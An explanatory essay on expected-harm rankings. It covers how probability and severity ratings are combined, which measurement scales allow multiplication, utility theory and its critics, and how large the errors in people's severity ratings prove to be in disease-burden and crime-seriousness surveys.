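# Uncertain Harm Ratings and the Usefulness of Expected-Harm Rankings

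## What is an expected-harm ranking and what is it used for?

An expected-harm ranking is a list of hazards ordered by how much damage each does, on average, over some period. To make one, an analyst estimates how often each hazard will occur and how bad it will be when it does, multiplies the two, and sorts the hazards by the result, from largest to smallest. Engineers have long used the same arithmetic for nuclear plants and airliners, and people who assess AI systems now use versions of it.

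Organisations rank hazards by expected harm because they cannot remove every hazard and must decide which to address first. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that trying to remove them all can waste an organisation's resources. But many hazards have no long record of past events from which to estimate likelihood and severity. Both numbers are then people's judgements, with errors of unknown size, and it is far from obvious that the resulting ranking is useful.

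### From two numbers to an order

Expected harm is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its severity:

$$E = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$$

Suppose a hazard has a 5% chance each year of causing a loss of 20 units, a 5% chance of causing a loss of 180, and otherwise causes no loss. (A unit can be any fixed amount of damage, say $10,000.) Its expected harm is 0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 180 = 10 units a year. An analyst can get the same answer more quickly by treating the hazard as a single event that happens about once in ten years and causes an average loss of 100, since 0.1 × 100 = 10. This shortcut hides the spread between 20 and 180. That doesn't change the expected harm, but people who dread the larger loss more than in proportion to its size may object. Utility theory deals with that objection.

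The first factor can be a frequency or a probability. A frequency is the number of events per unit of time and can exceed 1, while a probability lies between 0 and 1 and applies to a stated period. The two are nearly equal for rare events. If events arrive independently at a steady rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The difference is large for common events. At three events a year, the chance of at least one is 95%, and an analyst who multiplied the severity by 0.95 instead of 3 would understate the expected harm by more than two thirds. Raters' answers also aren't comparable if one gives the chance within a decade and another the chance per year. At a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one event is 63% over ten years, compared with 9.5% over one.

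The second factor is severity. Sometimes it is measured, for example as the average repair bill. Where no measurement exists, people judge how bad an outcome would be and give it a number, called a severity score. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and colleagues, 2022) offers a scale for such ratings. The scale comes largely from an older NIST table for rating impacts, with added factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society.

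Four invented hazards will serve as the running example from here on.

| Hazard | Events per year | Severity (loss units) | Expected harm (loss units per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 0.01 | 800 | 8 |
| C | 0.05 | 40 | 2 |
| D | 0.001 | 500 | 0.5 |

Multiplying severity by frequency ranks the hazards A, B, C, D. Severity alone would rank them B, D, A, C, and frequency alone A, C, B, D. Hazard D is the second most severe, but it ranks last because it happens once in a thousand years. If that frequency of 0.001 per year is a guess, D's rank depends on the guess.

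The maker of a ranking chooses whether to multiply probability by harm, and neither of the two best-known general guides prescribes it. NIST defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but doesn't specify how to combine them. *Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 31000, is looser still. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", including good effects, and lets each organisation decide how to determine the level of a risk. It also uses "likelihood" for any chance of something happening, whether expressed as a number or in general terms. An organisation can therefore follow the standard and rate an event as "unlikely", even though that rating can't be multiplied.

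(Both texts are still in force, and both bodies are rewriting them. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023, and ISO's committee draft of a third edition is under review. NIST has a revision in progress. According to the notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those are changes of subject matter and leave the method of setting priorities alone.)

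### What a number on a scale can mean

Whether a severity score can go into a product depends on the scale it comes from.

An **ordinal scale** gives only the order of items. Suppose a panel sorts the four hazards by severity and scores them C = 1, A = 2, D = 3, B = 4. The order is correct, but the scores don't show that the loss increases fivefold from A to D (100 to 500) and by only 60% from D to B (500 to 800).

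A **ratio scale** has a true zero, so it is meaningful to call one loss "twice as bad" as another. Money lost and lives lost are both examples. Hazard B's 800 units are eight times hazard A's 100, and converting the losses from dollars to euros preserves that ratio because it multiplies every figure by the same number.

On a **logarithmic scale**, each step multiplies the quantity by about the same factor. If level 1 means 10 loss units, level 2 means 100 and level 3 means 1,000, then a hazard at level 3 is a hundred times as severe as one at level 1, not three times. Such scales suit hazards that range from nuisances to disasters, but analysts must add the logarithms of two quantities to multiply the quantities themselves. In powers of ten, hazard A's frequency is −1 and its severity is 2, so the sum is 1, which represents an expected harm of 10 units a year. Multiplying the two levels would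 give −2, which has no meaning.

Questionnaire labels often do not make clear which scale the raters had in mind. A "4 out of 5" could be on any of these scales, and two members of the same panel could mean different things by it.

### Two ways to be wrong

Rating error is the difference between a rating and the value it is meant to estimate. For a ranking, the pattern of the errors matters as much as their size.

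Independent error varies from hazard to hazard without a pattern. Suppose the true expected harms are 8 for A and 12 for B. The raters estimated 10 and 8, so they rated A a quarter too high and B a third too low. Neither error is large for a guess about rare events, but together they produce a **rank reversal**, a pair of hazards ranked in the opposite order to their true expected harms.

Shared error multiplies the estimates for all hazards by the same factor. If the raters in the example underestimated everything threefold, perhaps because they all took "loss unit" to mean too large a loss, then the true figures are 30, 24, 6 and 1.5. The ranking is still correct even though every number in the last column of the table is far too low.

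Many real errors fit neither definition. For example, raters may overrate hazards that have been in the news but not others, which can reverse ranks just as independent error can.

ISO's standard lists "sensitivity and confidence levels" among the things a risk analysis should consider. It recommends that analysts document differences of opinion, biases and the limits of their techniques, and report them to decision makers. It also acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe, and advises combining several techniques in such cases. But it gives no rule for how uncertainty should affect the order of priorities, so an organisation can follow the standard, attach a note on uncertainty to its ranking, and still act on the ranking without taking that uncertainty into account.

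### Four uses

People use these rankings to decide what to examine first, divide a budget, choose between two options, and check a hazard against a fixed limit. The order alone is enough for deciding what to examine first or choosing between two options that cost the same. Dividing a budget or checking a limit requires absolute amounts of harm, so a ranking can have the right order and still be useless for those tasks.

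A team can use an expected-harm ranking to decide which hazard to examine first. If it has time to study only one this month, it takes the one at the top, and it does not need to know whether that hazard is slightly worse than the next or fifty times worse. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that sets out what users of the framework should achieve, describes almost the same use. Organisations choose ways to measure the risks they have listed, "starting with the most significant AI risks", and should document the risks they will not or cannot measure. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST points out that a failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. Documenting unmeasured risks is important because a hazard that nobody managed to rate is missing from the ranking, and readers can easily mistake it for one at the bottom.

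**Dividing a budget.** Even the crude rule of splitting money in proportion to expected harm requires more than a ranking, because the shares depend on the ratios between the hazards' expected harms. In the example, A gets just under half of the money, B 39%, C about 10% and D about 2%. The rule is also a poor one because it ignores how much harm the money would prevent. Suppose one programme would cut hazard A by a tenth and another, at the same price, would halve hazard B. The first would prevent 1 unit of harm a year and the second 4, so the second is the better purchase even though A ranks above B.

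The NIST chapter has organisations prioritise the treatment of risks by impact, likelihood "and available resources or methods", so a large hazard that nobody knows how to reduce need not take up the budget. NIST's companion playbook, *Manage*, replaces the "and" with "or", which read literally would let an organisation prioritise by impact alone. The playbook describes a cruder rule in ordinary practice, where the risks that people deem more serious get more attention and resources. ISO's standard has organisations select treatments by balancing the benefits against cost, effort and disadvantages, then write a plan that identifies the order in which to carry them out. Because the plan ranks treatments rather than hazards, a list of hazards sorted by expected harm is at most one input to it.

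A budget that covers different kinds of hazards also needs a common unit. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft on this problem for information and communications technology, which opened for comment in October 2026. Under the draft, organisations would express technical risks in financial, mission and reputational terms comparable with their other risks, so that executives can allocate resources between them. Money is measured on a ratio scale, but people usually rate reputation on an ordinal scale at most, so comparing the two can show at most which harm is greater, not by how much.

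Suppose a plant can run its process in one of two ways. The first carries hazard A, with 10 units of expected harm a year, and the second carries hazard B, with 8. If both cost the same to run, the ranking is enough to choose the second. If the second costs 3 more a year, in the same units, the ranking is not enough, because the extra cost exceeds the 2 units of harm avoided. A ranking of hazards is never enough to decide whether to deploy a system, because it leaves out the system's benefits. NIST describes it as standard practice to weigh an AI system's negative risks against its benefits before deciding whether the system is the right solution.

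**Checking against a fixed limit.** A ranking alone can't show whether a hazard exceeds a fixed limit, because each hazard is compared with the limit rather than with the other hazards. Suppose the plant's owners accept no hazard with an expected harm above 5 units a year. According to the ratings, A and B exceed the limit and C and D don't. But with the threefold shared error, C's true expected harm is 6, so C also exceeds the limit, even though the ranking is still correct.

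The official texts give this use the most weight, and it also demands the most from the numbers. In what ISO calls risk evaluation, an organisation compares the results of an analysis with criteria it set beforehand, to find out where it needs to act further. It may also decide to do more analysis or to do nothing. NIST wants a system's developers to show before deployment that its remaining negative risk does not exceed their risk tolerance, meaning the risk they are ready to bear in pursuit of their objectives. Where the level is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, NIST advises stopping development and deployment safely until people can manage the risk. Neither body supplies the limit, so each organisation has to find its own. NIST expressly declines to prescribe a tolerance and allows that its framework may not yet be applicable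 where nobody can settle on one.

### When a ranking is decision-relevant

A ranking is **decision-relevant** when some available choice depends on it and is better made with it than without it.

The first half rules out rankings that don't affect the choice. If the plant has four analysts and four hazards, and each analyst will study a different hazard this month, all four hazards get studied whatever their order. If the plant has only one analyst, the same ranking, with the same errors, determines which hazard gets studied. Decision-relevance therefore depends on the choice as well as the ranking, so it makes little sense to ask whether a ranking is useful in general.

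The second half rules out rankings that change a choice for the worse. People would usually have done something anyway, so a ranking has to be compared with what they would have done without it. Without the table, the one remaining analyst might have gone by severity alone and started with B, but with it she starts with A. If the true figures are 8 for A and 12 for B, she would have chosen better by severity alone. Nobody knows the true figures at the time, so "better" has to mean better on average over the errors that the ratings might plausibly contain. Working out that average requires some idea of how large those errors are, and some assurance that the severity numbers can meaningfully be multiplied.

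## What must a severity score mean before it can be multiplied by a probability?

Multiplying severity scores by probabilities ranks hazards sensibly only if the scores measure severity in the right way. With deaths or money, the product has a clear meaning. A 1% chance of ten deaths and a 10% chance of one death both come to 0.1 expected deaths, though whether they are equally bad is a question about values. For harms without a natural unit, such as lost public trust, even the severity score has to come from a value judgement. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that shows when such judgements yield numbers fit to multiply by probabilities.

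### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A hazard is a lottery in this sense, since it causes harm with some probability and otherwise nothing happens. Von Neumann and Morgenstern set four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
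- **Transitivity:** if the person likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then they like X at least as much as Z.
- **Continuity:** if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as getting Y for certain.
- **Independence:** if the person prefers X to Y, they also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when both lotteries otherwise lead to the same thing.

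The theorem is that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility.

The proof constructs the utilities, starting with 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent lottery, until only the best and the worst remain. The total chance of the best outcome is the original lottery's expected utility, and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

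The choice of 0 and 1 for the worst and best outcomes was arbitrary. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 0.75. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok must be 4. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences, and so does any other set made by multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding a constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, where multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. On either scale it makes sense to call one rise in temperature twice as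 large as another, but 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C.

### Why severity needs a true zero

Utility therefore has no true zero, yet a severity score must have one. Write $u_0$ for the utility of nothing happening and $u_H$ for the utility of the harm. A hazard that causes the harm with probability $p$ has expected utility

$$p\,u_H + (1-p)\,u_0 = u_0 - p\,(u_0 - u_H).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every hazard, so only the second, the probability times the utility lost, affects the ranking. Severity should therefore be the drop in utility from "nothing happens" to the harm. The subtraction removes the arbitrary constant and leaves only the arbitrary unit. Severity is then a ratio scale in the sense of Narens (1981), because all its proper numberings are positive multiples of one another.

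If a severity scale does not score "no harm" as zero, the expected-harm ranking can change. Suppose one hazard has a probability of 0.5 and a severity of 2, and another has a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 12. Their expected harms are 1 and 1.2, so the second ranks higher. If the rating form scores "no harm" as 1 instead, both severities rise by one point, to 3 and 13. The products are then 1.5 and 1.3, and the first hazard ranks higher. The extra point adds 0.5 to the first product and only 0.1 to the second because it is multiplied by the probability. A scale that starts too high therefore favours likely hazards over rare ones. An analyst who knows the score for "no harm" can correct this by subtracting it from every rating before multiplying.

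Multiplying severity by a frequency requires one more assumption, which doesn't follow from the theorem. If a hazard occurs three times a year, multiplying its severity by 3 assumes that three occurrences are three times as bad as one. That is plausible for broken windows, but less so for large losses at a firm that can survive one in a year but not two.

### Asking people for severities

A **standard gamble** obtains severities on this scale by following the proof of the theorem almost step by step. The analyst gives "no harm" a severity of 0 and the worst outcome on the list a severity of 100. To place another outcome, say a month's lost production, the analyst asks a rater to choose between suffering it for certain and taking a gamble with a chance $q$ of the worst outcome and otherwise no harm. The analyst varies $q$ until the rater is indifferent, and the severity is then $100q$. A rater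 who is indifferent at a 5% chance of the worst outcome has given the lost production a severity of 5. (On the loss figures for the four invented hazards, A's loss for certain should match a one-in-eight chance of B's.)

The method assumes that raters weigh probabilities at face value. But according to prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's description of how people actually choose, people give small probabilities too much weight. Suppose a rater thinks a month's lost production is 5% as bad as the worst outcome, but reacts to a 1% chance as if it were 5%. The rater will be indifferent at $q$ = 0.01, and the analyst will record a severity of 1 instead of 5. The distortion doesn't cancel across the list, because raters misjudge a 1% chance and a 40% chance by different factors.

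The problem grows with the range of harms. If the worst outcome is a million times as bad as the mildest, a rater has to choose between chances as small as one in a million and one in ten million. An analyst can avoid such tiny chances by comparing a mild harm with a moderate one, the moderate one with a severe one, and so on, and then multiplying the results, but this also multiplies any errors in the comparisons.

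When asked what chance of death they would accept for a gain of $10, many people answer that no chance is small enough. This answer violates continuity and leaves the analyst without a value of $q$, and so without a severity for death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on decision theory argues that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note they had dropped, despite a very small chance of being killed by a car. This shows that most people do make the trade, but not that they can state the rate at which they make it. Some people who refuse to name a chance may also object to the question itself, for example because they think nobody should put a price on another person's life.

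Other raters may have no preference to report. The same article questions whether everyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching sixty. Someone who can't compare two harms violates completeness, and giving each harm a single number would hide that.

Even a perfect set of gambles measures severity for only one rater. Two raters can both score the worst outcome 100 and a month's lost production 5, even if one finds the worst outcome horrific and the other finds it only quite bad. Averaging a panel's severities assumes that 100 means the same amount of badness to everyone, an assumption the theorem does not support. It is easier to defend when the panel estimates a shared quantity, such as the cost to a company, than when each member reports a personal preference.

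### Scores from a five-level form

A quicker way to collect severities is a form with five levels, from "very low" to "very high". The levels have an order, but the numbers printed beside them are a convention. Suppose hazard X has likelihood level 4 and severity level 2, and hazard Y has likelihood level 2 and severity level 5. Multiplying the level numbers gives 8 for X and 10 for Y, so Y ranks higher. If a second analyst keeps the same severity levels in the same order but numbers them 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the products become 16 for X and 14 for Y, and X ranks higher.

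| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity level | Score with severities 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Score with severities 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | second | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Y | 2 | fifth | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 7 = 14 |

The order of the hazards reverses although no rater has changed their mind. Rankings by expected score can reverse in the same way. An even chance of outcomes scored 2 and 4 has an expected score of 3, which is higher than the 2.5 for an even chance of outcomes scored 0 and 5. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second expected score to 5, making it the higher of the two.

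*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) recounts the psychologist S. S. Stevens's argument that people should use only statistics that survive a change from one legitimate numbering to another. Comparisons of length hold in both inches and centimetres, but renumbering ordinal scores can change which of two products is larger. A hazard with the higher level on both likelihood and severity still has the larger product under any positive numbering that keeps the levels in order. X and Y each have the higher level on one of the two, so an analyst who knows only the levels cannot rank them.

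*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes numbering the same five labels from 1 to 5, from 0 to 4, or by repeated doubling. A 0 is especially harmful when ratings are multiplied, because it makes the result 0 however high the other rating is. Krisper also criticizes failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to examine how products can fail. Its ten-point severity scale runs from annoyances through lost functions to safety failures, and engineers multiply the severity rating by other ratings to get a "risk priority number".

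Krisper treats the numbers on such forms as placeholders for words, with no mathematical foundation. This is too strong for forms that define their levels in dollars or deaths, because the definitions show how far apart the levels are. If the levels are evenly spaced and start at no harm, multiplying their numbers by probabilities is a fair approximation. A form that offers only the words "moderate" and "major" provides no justification for doing so.

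Levels defined in dollars or deaths are often logarithmic, though, and then the analyst has to add the likelihood and severity levels instead of multiplying them. If each step on both scales means a factor of ten, a hazard with likelihood level 1 and severity level 5 has the same expected harm as one at level 3 on both. Their sums are both 6, but their products are 5 and 9. For a given sum, the product of two levels is largest when they are equal, so multiplying logarithmic levels systematically pushes both rare disasters and frequent nuisances down the ranking.

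An example from Krisper shows the effect. A car leaks half a litre of oil every week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every half-year. On a four-level form with roughly logarithmic steps, the car gets impact 2 and frequency 3, for a score of 6, while the plane gets impact 4 and frequency 1, for a score of 4. The car scores higher even though it leaks 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres, which doesn't change the order. Adding the levels instead of multiplying them gives 5 for each, so the two tie. The remaining error comes from the coarse levels, since the top impact level covers everything above 10 litres.

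ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, has engineers rate a dangerous situation for severity, exposure and how well a driver could control it, then add the ratings to determine how strict the safety requirements are. Krisper also objects to this arithmetic, since the ranks are ordinal. But Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic, and if each step on a scale multiplies its quantity by the same factor, addition is the right operation. Starting such a scale at 1 instead of 0 doesn't change the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every hazard's sum. However, the scales need to share the same factor. If a step in likelihood means ten times and a step in severity only about three times, two steps of severity are worth about one of likelihood, and a plain sum gives severity about twice the weight it should have.

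### Should anyone rank by expected harm?

So far the problem has been how to measure severity. Some critics would object to multiplying severity by probability even if both were measured perfectly, because they reject the idea that a small chance of a large harm can be equivalent to a large chance of a small one.

The most familiar complaint about expected harm is that it ignores risk aversion. Many people would choose a certain loss of $1,000 over a 1% chance of losing $100,000, although the expected loss is the same, and insurance companies profit from that preference. A related complaint concerns catastrophes. One accident that kills a thousand people may seem worse than a thousand accidents that kill one person each, because it can also destroy a town and the institutions that would have helped the survivors.

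Defenders of expected utility reply that both complaints concern the unit of severity, not the multiplication. They say severity should measure lost utility, which need not be proportional to money or deaths. Suppose a regulator regards an accident that kills $n$ people as $n^{1.2}$ times as bad as a single death. A thousand deaths then have a severity of about 3,980, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of them has an expected harm of nearly 4, compared with 1 for one certain death. Similarly, defenders say that people who object to replacing possible losses of 20 and 180 with their average of 100 should average the utilities lost instead.

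Fairness is a harder case. Suppose a city must put a dangerous plant beside one of two villages, and it will do equal harm in either. If the city is indifferent between the two sites, independence requires it to be indifferent between choosing a site outright and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin is fairer, and the economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967. The reply is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "harm to the east village after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "harm to the east village because officials picked it", and less bad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on decision theory points out, a description of an outcome can include whatever matters morally, even how somebody brought it about.

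These replies create two practical problems. First, if a rater reports deaths, somebody still has to convert them into utility, and people will disagree about how to do it. In the regulator's case, using an exponent of 1.2 instead of 1 made the accident four times as severe. Second, an organisation can easily count the same concern twice. A severity from a standard gamble already reflects how much the rater dreads the worst outcome, so adding a bonus for catastrophes makes them look worse than the raters think they are.

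Some people hold that no gain justifies any chance of a catastrophe, and no finite severity can represent that view. If the severity is infinite, every hazard that might cause the catastrophe has infinite expected harm, and the ranking can't distinguish a chance of one in ten from a chance of one in a billion. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches avoid this with a lexicographic theory, which gives up continuity, the assumption that a small enough chance of any harm can be worth taking for a gain. Roughly, the theory compares options first by their chance of catastrophe and uses ordinary harm only to break ties. They offer it as a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that decision makers should err on the side of caution when an outcome might be catastrophic. H. Orri Stefánsson objects that the theory is too sensitive to trivial differences when the harm comes in degrees, as in public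 health, and Bartha, DesRoches and Daniel Steel have published a reply. The objection has force for a ranking of hazards, because the theory would put whichever hazard had the higher chance of catastrophe first, however small the difference and however large the other harms, so the order would depend on rough estimates of tiny probabilities.

### Allais, Buchak and the limits of the reply

In the early 1950s the economist Maurice Allais found a pattern of choices that no set of utilities for the prizes can explain. In one version, a draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the prize.

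| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. For the first preference to maximise expected utility, 0.34 × u($2,400) must exceed 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0). The second preference requires the opposite inequality. Tickets 35 to 100 pay the same within each pair, so by the independence axiom they should not affect which lottery people prefer, but they do. An extra 1% chance of getting nothing seems to bother people more when they would otherwise be certain to win than when it raises the chance from 66% to 67%. Someone who would pay more to cut a risk of harm from 1% to zero than from 67% to 66% has the same attitude.

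A defender of expected utility can describe the outcomes more fully here too. Getting nothing in L1 means getting nothing after giving up a guaranteed $2,400, and the regret makes it worse than getting nothing in L3. Giving the two outcomes separate utilities removes the conflict. But redescribing outcomes this way can make any choices fit the theory, so unless there is some limit on which differences may count, the theory no longer rules anything out. It also makes the severity of an outcome depend on what else might have happened. The same loss can then have different severities in different decisions, so an analyst compiling a list of hazards can't record its severity once and reuse it.

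Another difficulty is that if risk aversion comes only from each extra dollar adding less utility, refusing a small bet can imply refusing very favourable large ones. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that someone who maximises expected utility and would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum. Yet few people who would refuse the small bet would refuse a coin toss that risked $1,000 to win a billion dollars.

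The philosopher Lara Buchak concludes that there are two kinds of risk aversion and that expected utility can represent only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on rivals to the theory illustrates this with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, so it has no value to them. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first but cares more about being sure of some coffee. Expected utility has to explain both preferences by saying that the second cup adds less utility than the first. Buchak instead keeps the second drinker's utilities as they are and adds a risk function $r$, which controls how much weight the better outcomes get. A lottery is worth the utility of its worst outcome plus, for each better outcome, the gain in utility over the next-worse one multiplied by $r(p)$, where $p$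 is the probability of doing at least that well. If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^{1.2}$ and utility equals dollars, the lotteries L1 to L4 are worth about 2,398, 2,400, 661 and 658, which matches the common choices of L2 over L1 and L3 over L4.

Critics of such theories argue that people who follow them may abandon a plan halfway through without learning anything unexpected, or turn down free information. Expected utility avoids both problems, which is one reason many decision theorists keep independence as a rule of rationality despite the Allais paradox.

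For a hazard that causes a loss with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, Buchak's formula replaces $p$ with $1 - r(1-p)$. With the risk function above, a probability of 0.5 becomes about 0.565, which is 1.13 times as large. A probability of 0.1 is multiplied by 1.19, and very small probabilities by almost 1.2. Because the factor is nearly the same for all rare hazards, it acts like a shared error and hardly affects their order. A 10% hazard and a 0.1% hazard would swap places only if their expected harms were already within about 1% of each other. Stronger risk aversion matters more when common and rare hazards are on the same list. With $r(p) = p^2$, a probability of 0.5 is multiplied by 1.5 and a very small one by almost 2.

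This calculation treats each hazard separately. An organisation that faces many hazards would have to apply Buchak's formula to its total losses, and a loss would then count for more if it tends to occur in years that are already bad. How much a hazard matters would therefore depend on the other hazards, and a list with one number per hazard cannot show that dependence.

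## How large are the errors in people's severity and probability ratings?

Measuring the error in a rating requires the true value, which is rarely recorded for severity. Researchers instead measure disagreement, for example between two groups of raters or between one person's answers to the same question on two occasions. If two ratings of the same quantity differ by some factor, at least one of them is wrong by at least the square root of that factor. For example, if they differ by a factor of 9, both are wrong by a factor of 3 when the true value is three times the lower rating, and one is wrong by more when the true value is anything else. Disagreement doesn't set a maximum for the error, because raters who agree can all be wrong.

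Probabilities are easier to check, at least for common events, because researchers can count how many of the events happened.

### Severity ratings for diseases and injuries

The largest collection of severity ratings comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the health lost to different diseases and injuries. The study gives each condition a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death) and multiplies it by the number of people living with the condition, much as an expected-harm ranking multiplies severity by frequency.

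In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) estimated weights for 220 conditions from the answers of 30,230 people. Of these, 13,902 took part in household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and the rest answered on the web. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people and chose the healthier one, without having to give a number. The researchers inferred the distance between two conditions from how often respondents disagreed. In their statistical model, two conditions are one unit apart if 84% of respondents call the first person healthier, half a unit apart if 69% do, and equally bad if opinion splits evenly.

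These distances have no true zero. To turn them into weights between 0 and 1, the researchers gave some web respondents the harder task of comparing the benefits of programmes that prevent deaths with those of programmes that prevent illness.

The surveys agreed well. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except for Bangladesh's, at 0.75. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers lie on a straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) These correlations slightly overstate the agreement, because the pool includes each survey's own results. But the results from the web respondents, who had the most schooling, and the Tanzanian respondents, who had the least, still had a correlation of 0.89 with each other.

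Individual answers were less consistent. In *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015), 7,810 people compared the same pair of conditions at the start and end of a questionnaire. Of these, 71% gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

The 2015 study also showed how much the weights depend on the descriptions. It added 30,660 respondents from four European countries and revised the descriptions of 30 conditions. The weight for complete hearing loss rose 6.5-fold, from 0.033 to 0.215, after the researchers added difficulty communicating and relating to other people to its description. The weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 after they added incontinence.

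The published uncertainty range for complete hearing loss had been 0.020 to 0.052, so the new weight was four times the upper limit. The range accounted for sampling error but couldn't account for the error from telling everyone surveyed too little about deafness.

Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, repeated the survey with 37,318 people in Japan. The conditions ranked in a similar order to the global one (rank correlation 0.88), but 55 of the 226 weights differed from the global weights by more than a factor of two, and 23 by more than a factor of three. Losing a toe got a weight of 0.080 in Japan and 0.006 in the global study, a thirteenfold difference.

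Some of these differences may reflect real differences in values, in which case neither weight is wrong. The researchers suggest that Japan might use its own weights for domestic decisions. But values can't explain why a moderate infection got a weight of 0.424 and a severe one only 0.242. Four of the 28 conditions with several grades of severity had grades in the wrong order. The researchers suspect that the Japanese translations caused this. Chance is an unlikely cause, since there were 37,000 respondents.

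The weights also depend heavily on the harder question about health programmes. It produced no valid answers in the four European countries, and in Japan about half the respondents chose the programme against illness regardless of its severity. Both research teams therefore used the answers from the original web survey instead, and *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* took its anchors from the 2013 weights. The comparisons of pairs have been repeated on tens of thousands of people, but the ratios between the weights still depend on one self-selected group's answers. If those answers stretched the scale by 20%, a tenfold ratio between two small weights would become a sixteenfold one, and the other surveys would not reveal the error.

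### Crimes, seabirds and the number harmed

High correlations can hide disagreement about the items that a ranking most needs to separate. Miethe (1984), in *Types of Consensus in Public Evaluations of Crime*, reanalysed ratings from 200 Baltimore residents who had scored the seriousness of crimes from 1 to 9. The average ratings of Black and white residents correlated at 0.897 across all 140 crimes, but at 0.667 across the 26 property crimes. Nearly everyone rates murder above loitering, and a few such easy comparisons raise the overall figure. In another data set that Miethe cites, the correlation between adult and juvenile offenders fell from 0.96 to 0.59 once he left out the assaults.

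A correlation also ignores differences in average level, such as Black residents rating the crimes about 0.4 points more serious. Age, sex, race, schooling and experience of crime together explained only 9% to 19% of the variation in how individuals rated a given crime, depending on the type of crime. The remaining variation was particular to individual raters, and averaging over many raters removes most of it.

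Averaging can't help if raters answer a different question from the one the analyst had in mind. *Public perceptions of the seriousness of crime* (Adriaenssen et al., 2018) found, in a Belgian survey with 1,278 valid responses, that people judged seriousness more by how wrong an act was than by its consequences. Such ratings could be stable and still be poor measures of harm. Data on AI incidents can have a similar problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weights incidents with self-driving cars by analysts' ratings of their importance to national security. The paper acknowledges that these ratings may not match road-safety experts' scales, which run from property damage to death.

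People also respond weakly to the number harmed, a pattern known as scope insensitivity. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The first group read that 2,000 birds died each year, the second 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The third group's answer was only 10% higher than the first's, although the harm was 100 times larger. Using these payments as severity ratings would therefore understate the ratio between the largest and smallest harms by a factor of about 90.

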